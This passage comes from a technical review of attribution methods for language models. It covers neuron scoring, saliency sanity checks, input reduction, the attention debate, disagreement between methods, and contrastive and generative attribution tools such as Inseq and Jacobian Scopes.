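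They offer this as an explanation but do not measure it in the main experiments. It is plausible for single neurons, but it doesn't mean that lower layers matter less as a whole. By completeness, the residual stream accounts for the same total change in output at every depth, so low scores for individual neurons can mean that the effect is spread over many neurons or that their contributions cancel. In the ranking model, Vast and colleagues found the most important neurons concentrated in the last two layers, with a smaller concentration in layers 7 to 12.

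Lin and colleagues moved to the last possible place, the vector from which the model computes its logits. They used two targets:

- Forward-IG gives the model a sentence such as "The gender of this sensitive person is …" and measures how strongly the prediction favours one group. The target is 1 divided by the entropy, which is large when the probability is concentrated on one answer.
- Backward-IG puts different groups into the same sentence and measures how much the predicted stereotype words differ between them.

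In both cases they scaled an entry of the vector from 0 to its actual value, averaged the scores over many sentences, and fixed the highest-scoring entries at a constant.

WinoBias tests for gender stereotypes about occupations. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often a model chose the stereotypical word and how often it chose the anti-stereotypical one. "Other" is the share of cases in which it chose neither.

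| Method | Gap, Llama-3.1 8B | Other | Gap, Llama-3.2 3B | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.3 | 0 | 91.4 | 0 |
| IG² | 14.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 13.4 |
| Forward-IG | 5.1 | 0 | 18.7 | 0 |
| Backward-IG | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The new methods reduced the gap without making the models choose unrelated words. The effect was smaller on StereoSet, where a model chooses between stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and meaningless words. For gender, Forward-IG reduced how often Llama-3.1 preferred the stereotype from 77.3% to 68.8% of cases; 50% would be neutral. Lin and colleagues also repeated the intervention 50 times with random entries. In most categories this reduced bias less and damaged the model's language more, so the scores had identified useful entries.

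The comparison with IG² does not isolate the effect of the choice of layer, because the methods also differ in their targets and interventions. An intervention just before the logits can correct a biased answer without revealing where in the network the bias arose.

### Neurons with several functions

After scoring a neuron, people usually interpret the score by giving the neuron a name such as "negation" or "relevance". A common objection to these names is that one neuron may serve several unrelated functions, and that a network may represent a concept as a combination of many neurons.

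A small example shows how this affects the scores. Suppose a network keeps track of two properties of a sentence, u for whether the subject is plural and v for whether the sentence is in the past tense. It stores them in two hidden units that can take negative values:

a = u + v

b = u − v

The target depends only on the plural, F = u, which the network computes as (a + b)/2. With a baseline of zero, every contribution method in this section gives a the score a/2 and b the score b/2:

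| Sentence | a | b | Score of a | Score of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| u = 1, v = 3 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The tense has no effect on F, but it changes both scores and makes b appear to reduce the output. The scores are complete in both cases, so the completeness check would not reveal the problem. Scoring u and v directly would give (1, 0) for both sentences, but that requires knowing which combinations of neurons represent which properties.

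According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether single neurons in BERT have a recognisable meaning. They hypothesised that networks encode concepts in linear combinations of activations, and proposed several reasons why a neuron may only appear to have a clear meaning. One is the choice of dataset, since the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in a collection of film reviews will all be about films, whatever the neuron does. Another is that sentences close together in BERT's embedding space tend to have similar meanings, so the strongest examples may share a theme because they are neighbours.

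Side effects of interventions are also consistent with the objection. Suppressing the neurons that IG² found in Llama-3.2 lowered the model's preference for stereotypes on the gender part of StereoSet from 82.4% to 44.7%. But the model's preference for meaningful over meaningless words also fell, from 97.7% to 66.4%, so the neurons evidently affected more than bias.

The objection matters less for a single prediction, because conductance measures what a neuron contributed to that output, whatever the neuron does in other sentences. A set of neurons can also be more specific than any of its members: three neurons may each be active in many contexts but be active together only when the subject is plural. The objection matters more when researchers use scores from some sentences to label a neuron or to decide whether they can safely remove it. Dhamdhere and colleagues checked for this problem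 on 4,000 further sentences and found that even their negation filters had some other uses.

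## 2017 to 2022: tests that attribution maps failed

Researchers often draw attribution scores as a coloured map over an image or a sentence. From 2017, they tested whether these maps change when the model's behaviour changes and stay the same when it doesn't. Many maps failed. Some hardly depend on the model. Others correctly measure a local slope, but that slope explains little of the output. Two maps can also disagree because they measure different things, in which case both may be right. Most of the experiments used image models or small text classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about large language models.

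### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed how a network's input was encoded without changing its predictions. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same images with values from −1 to 0. If the new encoding adds a vector m to every input, the second network needs only a new constant in each first-layer neuron:

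new constant = b − w · m

where w stands for the neuron's weights and b for its old constant. The change in the constant cancels the change in the input, so all activations stay the same, and both networks had an accuracy of 98.3%. Kindermans and colleagues argued that an attribution method should give both networks the same scores, a requirement they called input invariance.

The worked network shows what can go wrong. Subtracting 1 from both token values and adjusting the biases to compensate gives h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1). The input (0.2, 0.3) becomes (−0.8, −0.7), and F is still 0.5.

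| Method | Scores, old encoding | Scores, new encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (0.2, 0.3) | (−0.8, −0.7) |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) in both encodings | (0.2, 0.3) | (−0.27, −0.23) |
| IG, baseline shifted with the input | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) |

In the new encoding, (0, 0) stands for what used to be (1, 1), where F is 1. The negative IG scores are therefore correct, but their baseline is two fully present tokens instead of two absent ones.

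The results on digits followed the same pattern. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed, while gradient × input and LRP failed. IG failed with a zero vector as its baseline but passed with a black image, whose pixel values had shifted with the encoding. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's maps over noisy copies of the input, got the same result as that method.

A black baseline stopped working when the shift differed from pixel to pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the constants to cancel it, the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps. With another shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a digit. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from the data, was unaffected.

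IG would have passed these tests too if the baseline had received the same shift as the images. The experiment is therefore better evidence against fixed baselines than against averaging gradients. Kindermans and colleagues also note that normalising the data to undo the shift would have let many of the methods pass. But they warn that a similar error would be hard to spot in a language model, whereas anyone would notice a cat in the map of a digit.

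### Randomising the weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, and computed a new map after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

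They compared the maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they still highlighted most of the digit after training on shuffled labels. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and GradCAM, also stayed the same when the weights were random.

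Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception had been randomised, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from the baseline, so random gradients produce a noisy copy of the image. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model, produces pictures much like some attribution maps. A map that outlines the right object may therefore contain no information about the network.

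Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, had objected to an earlier workshop version of this work, which reported rank correlations near 1 for IG on MNIST. They traced this result to two choices:

- The comparison ignored signs. With signs included, the correlation fell to 0 as the weights were randomised.
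- It included the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline these always score 0, and so many shared zeros produce a high correlation by themselves. Without them, and still ignoring signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two random vectors gives nearly the same figure, 0.424.

The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations both with and without signs. So IG scores depend on the weights, but a reader who looks only at the map's shape may not notice. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that attribution maps need better visualisation and did not claim to have shown that the methods are trustworthy.

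The problem is smaller for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised the layers of a BERT sentiment classifier. The median similarity between the old and new IG maps fell to about zero, whether or not they multiplied the averaged slopes by the difference from the baseline. They explain that a token's score is a sum over its embedding, in which positive and negative entries tend to cancel, so the maps don't preserve the input the way image maps can preserve the outline of a digit. The results were averaged over only ten examples.

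### What the randomisation test can show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the images used in the test. In MNIST, the digit is the only object in each image. A random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network's map should highlight it because it determines the label. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked correctly.

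They designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits, then trained one network to recognise the added shape and another to recognise the digit. Both were 99% accurate. In another, each image contained two small photographs, only one of which determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and the maps from untrained networks looked different.

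Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, so their results are weak evidence that guided backpropagation is accurate in general. But their examples show that a method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another. They also consider the test too weak to rank methods. Passing it shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way, and a program that converted the weights into arbitrary scores would also pass.

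*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the randomization test that starts at the output layer, but researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image transformer and reports that the maps change considerably.

### Deleting the lowest-scoring words

If low-scoring words are unimportant, deleting them should leave the words that the model relied on. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested this with a procedure they called input reduction:

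1. Score every word by gradient × input, with the model's confidence in its prediction as the target.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Repeat for as long as the prediction stays the same.

Feng and colleagues also ran a wider search that considered up to five low-scoring words at each step, to find the shortest possible input. The models performed three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the second sentence.

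The wider search reduced the inputs to an average of 2.3 words on SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 on SNLI, with little or no loss of confidence. When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People could not do the same. For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and gave the original and reduced versions to different groups of crowd workers. The table shows the workers' accuracy in per cent, or an overlap score (F1) for SQuAD. The last column is for new reduced inputs, made after a change to the models' training.

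| Task | Original | Reduced | Reduced, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Feng and colleagues mostly blame the models. One paragraph in SQuAD described where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised before the Super Bowl. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the word with the lowest score was "Broncos". Without that word, the question no longer specified a team, but the model's answer and confidence hardly changed. The low score correctly showed that the model did not need the word. The model was wrong to stay confident when the question no longer had a clear answer.

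The extra training made the models less certain about reduced inputs while keeping their accuracy on normal ones. Afterwards the average reduced input grew to 5.0 words on SQuAD, 2.2 on SNLI and 2.9 on VQA, and human accuracy improved in every row except "neither". Training on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. These results support the diagnosis of overconfidence, though people still did much worse on most of the reduced inputs than on the originals.

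The scores also changed sharply as words were deleted. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. Similarly, in the worked network at (1, 1), a token's ablation score rises from 0 to 1 once the other token is removed. Each score is correct for its input, but a ranking computed on the full sentence doesn't show which words can be removed together.

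### Misleading gradients

People can also deliberately make a model's gradients misleading, even when the gradients are computed correctly. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that a text model can keep its predictions while its gradients make irrelevant words look important. The paper tested this on text classification, question answering and a sentence-comparison task like SNLI. Input reduction gave misleading results too.

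A model's accuracy therefore cannot show whether its gradients are a good guide to what it relies on. Randomising the weights would not expose the problem either, because the method computes the model's gradients correctly. This is a serious concern for an auditor explaining a model from a supplier who wants to hide how it works. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because Wang and colleagues made the gradients misleading on purpose.

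### The attention debate

Some researchers used attention weights as explanations instead. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent text models. They first compared attention weights with gradients and other measures of importance, and found that the correlation was often weak. They then kept the rest of a trained model fixed and found different attention weights that produced nearly the same prediction. They argued that the original weights therefore could not be a faithful explanation.

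Such alternatives can exist when the vectors that attention combines are similar. Suppose an attention head adds up two vectors with weights 0.9 and 0.1. If the vectors are identical, swapping the weights leaves the sum unchanged. In a recurrent network, the vectors at neighbouring positions may contain much of the same information, so large changes in the weights can have little effect.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed both experiments. They questioned whether attention has to correlate with other measures to be valid, which is a reasonable objection because gradients can fail too. They also pointed out that Jain and Wallace had varied the attention weights independently of the parameters that compute them, so the trained model might never produce the alternative weights for any input. Even if several sets of weights lead to the same prediction,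 the actual set may still be one of several explanations.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes another test, in which Serrano and Smith removed tokens in order of importance and observed how quickly the model's decision changed. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients identified important tokens better than the weights alone. A weight measures how much of a vector the model takes in, and the gradient adds information about how the result affects the output.

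Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why researchers were trying to make attention faithful when input attribution methods already existed for this purpose. They pointed out that an attention weight covers only one step of the computation. This is a strong argument for using input attribution to find which words affected a prediction, but it doesn't make every gradient map reliable. Attention weights can still show where a head takes its information from. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) adds that both sides of the original debate had relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work arguing that the answer depends on the task.

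### The disagreement problem

Researchers had thus compared attention with gradients, but users also have to choose among the gradient methods and their alternatives. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) had already found low agreement between attention and several attribution methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often methods disagree and asked practitioners what they do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often run into disagreements. Most of them cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, including:

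- Feature agreement: the share of the top k features that two methods have in common.
- Rank agreement: the share of the top k that both methods also put in the same position.
- Signed rank agreement: the share that also has the same sign.

The study compared six methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients (IG), SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. The text model was an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic with 90.7% accuracy. The comparison used each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement, the share of top words that two methods have in common, was 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient × input. This is fairly high, since two random rankings would share only about a quarter of their top words.

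Rank agreement is a strict measure. If one method orders four words A, B, C, D and another orders them D, A, B, C, they select the same words but their rank agreement is 0. Rank correlation, which gives credit for similar orders, was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. The methods clearly disagreed about the news articles, but rank agreement overstates how much.

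The results on tabular data help explain the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features each. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with IG, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient × input and IG measure contributions, and these can rank features in opposite orders, as with the two investments.

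The same split appeared for logistic regression, a simple model whose coefficients can be read directly, so the complexity of neural networks cannot be the only cause. However, differences in what the methods measure do not explain all of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was similar or stronger for a neural network than for logistic regression, and suggest that complex models are harder for every method to approximate.

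On images, agreement depended heavily on which methods were compared and which features they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for IG and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people from academia and industry pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When the explanations disagreed, participants often chose a method for its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that contradicts expectations may be the one that reveals a fault in the model. Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation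 was. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, represents 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give more similar explanations. This would make it easier to choose between methods, but methods can agree on scores that aren't useful, as gradient × input and single-token ablation do when they both give zeros on the worked network.

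## From 2019: attribution for models that generate text

A classifier returns one label for each input, so one score per input token is enough to explain that label, but a model that generates text makes a new prediction for every token of its answer. Early attribution work on such models dealt mostly with machine translation. In 2019, for example, Ding, Xu and Koehn used saliency to match translated words with their source words. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues wrote in *Inseq* (2023) that interpretability research had still largely overlooked text generation, partly for lack of tools.

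### One target per generated token

Given a prompt x, the model generates an answer with tokens y₁, …, y_T. At step t, it computes the probability P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), picks a token and appends it to the input for later steps. Each step therefore has its own target for attribution. The scores form a matrix with a column for each generated token, and each column contains a score for every token that came before it.

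*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model continues "To innovate, one should" with "think outside the box". The word "innovate" receives 0.7 of the total score for "think", but 0.45 for "outside", 0.2 for "the" and 0.15 for "box". As the model generates the phrase, more of the score goes to the earlier words of the idiom, and the model's probability for the next word rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

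One forward pass over the prompt and the finished answer reproduces all T predictions, because no position depends on later ones. Gradient × input then needs one backward pass per answer token, or 200 for a 200-token answer. Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 10,000 for the same answer.

A user can supply any text, even text the model did not generate, and score how each prompt token affected the text's probability. This procedure, called forced decoding, is useful for investigating why a model did not give the correct answer.

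### Scoring a whole answer

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the answer stays fixed, the gradients add up in the same way, so a prompt token's gradient × input score for the whole answer is the sum of the scores in its row. Someone who needs only these totals can compute them with a single backward pass from the summed log-probability, without computing the matrix.

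Suppose a model answers "capital of Ireland" with "Dublin", and its vocabulary splits both names in two. With invented scores, the matrix might be:

| Input token | Score for "Dub" | Score for "lin" | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| of | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ire | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| land | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Dub | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Getting a single score for "Ireland" requires merging two rows. Their sum is 1.0, which keeps the column total unchanged. Their mean is 0.5, which would put "Ireland" below "capital". The entry with the largest absolute value is 1.4, but using it ignores the negative piece. Sums are the natural choice for contributions, but they tend to favour long spans. A passage of 100 tokens can outscore a decisive sentence of ten because its many small scores add up.

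More than half of the 3.7 total goes to "Dub", a token that the model generated. This is correct for the second step, because "lin" is an obvious continuation of "Dub". But the model generated "Dub" because of the prompt, and the scores don't reflect that. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so the backward pass ends at the token's embedding. In a long answer, later tokens often depend mainly on earlier generated ones, so the prompt can look less important than it was.

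By default, Inseq, the library from the 2023 paper, reduces the scores in a way that rules out such sums. In its tutorial, a translation with 13 source tokens and 12 target tokens produces a block of 13 × 12 × 512 numbers, since each embedding has 512 entries. The library takes the L2 norm over those entries, which removes the signs, and then rescales each column to add up to 1, which hides how much the input mattered at that step. Users who want to add up columns need to choose a different aggregation.

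### A shared shift in the logits

So far the target has been a log-probability. Many studies use the logit instead, which has a less obvious problem. For logits z, the softmax function gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same function of the input, g(x), to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that g can be any function, so the gradient of a single logit can take almost any form without changing the model's predictions.

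The worked network can illustrate this. Let F be the logit of "are", let the logit of "is" always be 0, and take the input (0.2, 0.3), where F = x₁ + x₂. Now add −3x₁ to both logits. The gradient × input scores are:

| Target | Original model | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | (0.2, 0.3) | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) |
| Log-probability of "are" | (0.08, 0.11) | (0.08, 0.11) |

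In the first row, the first token seems to switch from supporting "are" to opposing it, though the two models behave identically. Adding g to every logit doesn't change the difference between the logits, because g cancels. It also doesn't change the log-probability, log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), because both terms rise by g.

Other ways of scoring the same logit have the same problem. On this example, ablation and integrated gradients also change the first token's score from 0.2 to −0.4. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same argument about saliency maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on the image classifier VGG19. After a small alteration to the network, heatmaps computed from logits tended to highlight the same corner whatever the image showed, but heatmaps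 computed from probabilities did not change.

This matters even when nobody has tampered with the model, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not determine the part that all logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients still tend to look sensible because a classifier's logits also act as an implicit model of what the inputs in each class look like. In their experiments on small images, training that improved this implicit model made the gradients clearer, and training that worsened it made them less clear. A clear map of a logit may therefore partly show what is typical of a class instead of what decided the prediction.

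Log-probabilities have a drawback of their own, which is visible in their slope:

∂ log pᵢ/∂x = Σⱼ pⱼ · (∂zᵢ/∂x − ∂zⱼ/∂x)

This is an average of the logit differences between token i and every alternative, weighted by the alternatives' probabilities. When the model is almost certain of token i, these weights are all close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes. The average also mixes many comparisons, so a user who cares about only one can use that logit difference as the target.

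### Why this word and not that one

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that a single attribution map cannot explain why a model chose one word from tens of thousands. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last token before the prediction, here "from". That token helps explain why the model chose a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it chose "barking" over "crying".

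Contrastive attribution explains the difference between the chosen token, which Yin and Neubig call the target, and an alternative, the foil. For a token with embedding e, contrastive gradient × input is

score = Σₖ eₖ · ∂(z_target − z_foil)/∂eₖ

This equals the token's score for the target minus its score for the foil. With invented numbers:

| Token | Score for "barking" | Score for "crying" | Contrastive score |
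|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| from | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The contribution of "from" nearly cancels because the word supports both verbs. In Yin and Neubig's example, the contrast with "crying" pointed to "dog", and the contrast with "walking" pointed to "stop".

Contrastive versions of ablation work in the same way. For gradient norms, it matters whether the subtraction comes before or after taking the norm. If a token's gradient is (1, 0) for the target and (0, 1) for the foil, both L1 norms are 1 and their difference is 0, but the L1 norm of the difference between the gradients is 2. Yin and Neubig subtract first, because the token does affect the choice between target and foil.

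They tested the methods on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes the sentence ungrammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They chose 12 sets of 1,000 pairs covering five kinds of grammatical rule, and wrote simple programs to find the word that determines which version is correct, which is "Katherine" in this example. They then checked how highly each method ranked that word, using GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo.

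Contrastive scores generally matched the grammatical evidence better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction, which makes sense if ordinary maps concentrate on the nearest tokens. The test assumes, however, that the models use the grammatical evidence to choose the right word. If GPT-2 had picked "herself" because of some other cue, an accurate map would have scored lower.

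In a user study, people saw a prompt and two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Some saw no explanation, while others saw ordinary or contrastive scores from gradient × input or ablation. The 20 word pairs included ten from BLiMP and ten that GPT-2 often confused. Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations significantly improved people's guesses. The task favoured these explanations because people chose between the same two words that the explanation compared. The result still matters because people often want to know why a model preferred one word to another, but it may not extend to questions without an obvious foil.

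A contrast also leaves out whatever the two words have in common. Comparing "barking" with "crying" cannot show why the model predicted a verb at all, so a full explanation may need several foils.

### Inseq and Captum

Inseq works with translation models, which have a separate source text, and with models that simply continue a prompt. A typical analysis has five steps:

1. Load a model and select an attribution method.
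2. Let the model generate an answer, or supply one.
3. At each step, calculate the target and score the tokens before it. The default target is the probability of the next token, but users can choose another, such as a contrastive difference.
4. If needed, record other quantities for each step, such as the entropy of the prediction.
5. Combine the scores for each token or span and display the matrix.

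The 2023 paper used the library to study gender bias in machine translation, and the tutorial has a similar example. A model translates "I said hi to the manager" into Italian as "Ho salutato il manager", with the masculine article "il", although the English sentence does not specify a gender. With the feminine "la" as the foil, the scores point to "manager". The model's preference for "il" suggests bias, but the scores only show which word the preference came from. An article would depend on its noun in an unbiased model too, so the scores are not the clear evidence of bias that the tutorial takes them to be. A stronger test would compare many professions and check whether the preferred article follows the stereotype.

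The paper's other case study used layer attribution to look for factual knowledge inside GPT-2, so the rows of the matrix stand for internal parts of the model instead of words. A contrastive target with another city as the foil can address a problem that knowledge neurons had, because parts that promote both city names equally get no credit.

Two words are harder to contrast when they have different numbers of tokens. In the tutorial's hypothetical example, a vocabulary splits "helpless" into two pieces and "helpful" into three, so there is no obvious way to pair the pieces. The 2024 release lets users align the tokens of the two texts by hand or automatically. Subtracting one word's summed log-probability from the other's would avoid the alignment, but it would give each input token only one score for the whole word.

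The 2024 release also added a command for PECoRe, a procedure that finds which parts of an answer depend on the context, such as retrieved documents. It first compares the model's predictions with and without the context and selects the generated tokens where the two differ strongly. It then uses contrastive attribution to trace those tokens to words in the context.

Sarti and colleagues give an example in which a small language model answered a question about Hawaii using passages from Wikipedia. The scores were highest for the documents' index numbers when the answer cited two documents, and for the names of other islands when it added a remark about population. No part of the context stood out for the answer itself. Sarti and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the fact, so they asked the question again without any documents, and it still answered correctly. The model therefore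 did not need the context, though it may still have used it somewhat the first time.

Captum, which supplies many of Inseq's methods, has its own classes for language models. One wraps ablation and related methods, and another wraps gradient methods. Both can return scores for each generated token and for the whole answer. Users can also treat a phrase or a field in a prompt template as a single feature, so they don't have to merge token scores afterwards.

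### Jacobian Scopes: three targets, one backward pass

A single token may be the wrong target when several continuations would be equally good, as in translation. Liu and colleagues address this with Jacobian Scopes, the method from *Jacobian Scopes* that they compared with integrated gradients. They start from y, the final hidden vector from which the model computes its logits. The Jacobian Jₜ contains the slopes of every entry of y with respect to every entry of input token t's embedding. Computing all of it would take one backward pass per entry of y, often thousands. Liu and colleagues instead choose one direction v and calculate

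influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

This is the length of the gradient of the single number v · y, so one backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. The choice of v determines what the scores explain:

| Scope | Direction v | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The row of the output matrix for one word | That word's logit |
| Fisher | The direction in which a small step changes the probabilities most | The whole distribution |
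| Temperature | The direction of y itself | The model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is the familiar L2 norm of a logit's gradient. It therefore inherits the problem of the shared shift.

Fisher Scope finds its direction from the matrix

Fisher matrix = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where W is the output matrix that turns y into logits and p holds the probabilities. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction v. In a model with only two words and with y equal to their two logits, the Fisher matrix is p₁p₂ times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its leading direction is proportional to (1, −1), so Fisher Scope measures sensitivity of the difference between the two logits, just like a contrastive gradient norm. With a full vocabulary, the model's probabilities determine which words it contrasts. A direction that raises all logits equally has an eigenvalue of 0 and drops out.

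Liu and colleagues use the Fisher matrix because the plain gradient would be zero for every token. They measure changes to the distribution by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum at the actual input. The first nonzero term of its Taylor expansion is quadratic, and the Fisher matrix describes it. Fisher Scope keeps only the largest part of this term. Using 256 directions instead of one improved the results only slightly and took 256 times as many backward passes.

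Temperature Scope uses the length of y as its target. Increasing the length without changing the direction scales up all the logits by the same factor, which makes the distribution sharper. With two possible words, tripling the logits from (1, 0) to (3, 0) raises the first word's probability from 73% to 95%. Liu and colleagues designed this scope for number sequences, where a narrower peak over possible next values means greater confidence. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series with recurring patterns, earlier stretches that resembled the latest one received high scores. For a random walk, which has no such patterns, mostly recent values did.

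Liu and colleagues tested the scopes in the same token-removal experiment as integrated gradients, with zero vectors in place of the removed tokens. More negative numbers are again better. These are the results for the larger models:

| Model and task | Random | Gradient × input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
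| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.19 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −0.20 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Across six models and two tasks, the best scope significantly outperformed the best older method in 10 of 12 cases. One case was inconclusive, and for translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients did better than every scope, with −1.34. Most of the gains are small compared with the gap between any of these methods and random choice.

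Fisher and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well, given that neither uses the correct word and the test measures that word's probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that tokens which move the whole distribution are also the ones that likely predictions depend on. Fisher Scope may also have done well because it excludes changes common to all logits, which have no effect on the test. Semantic Scope measures everything that moves a logit, including those changes. A plain gradient norm of the log-probability would also exclude them, but the comparison doesn't include one, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

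### HETA and the argument from flat regions

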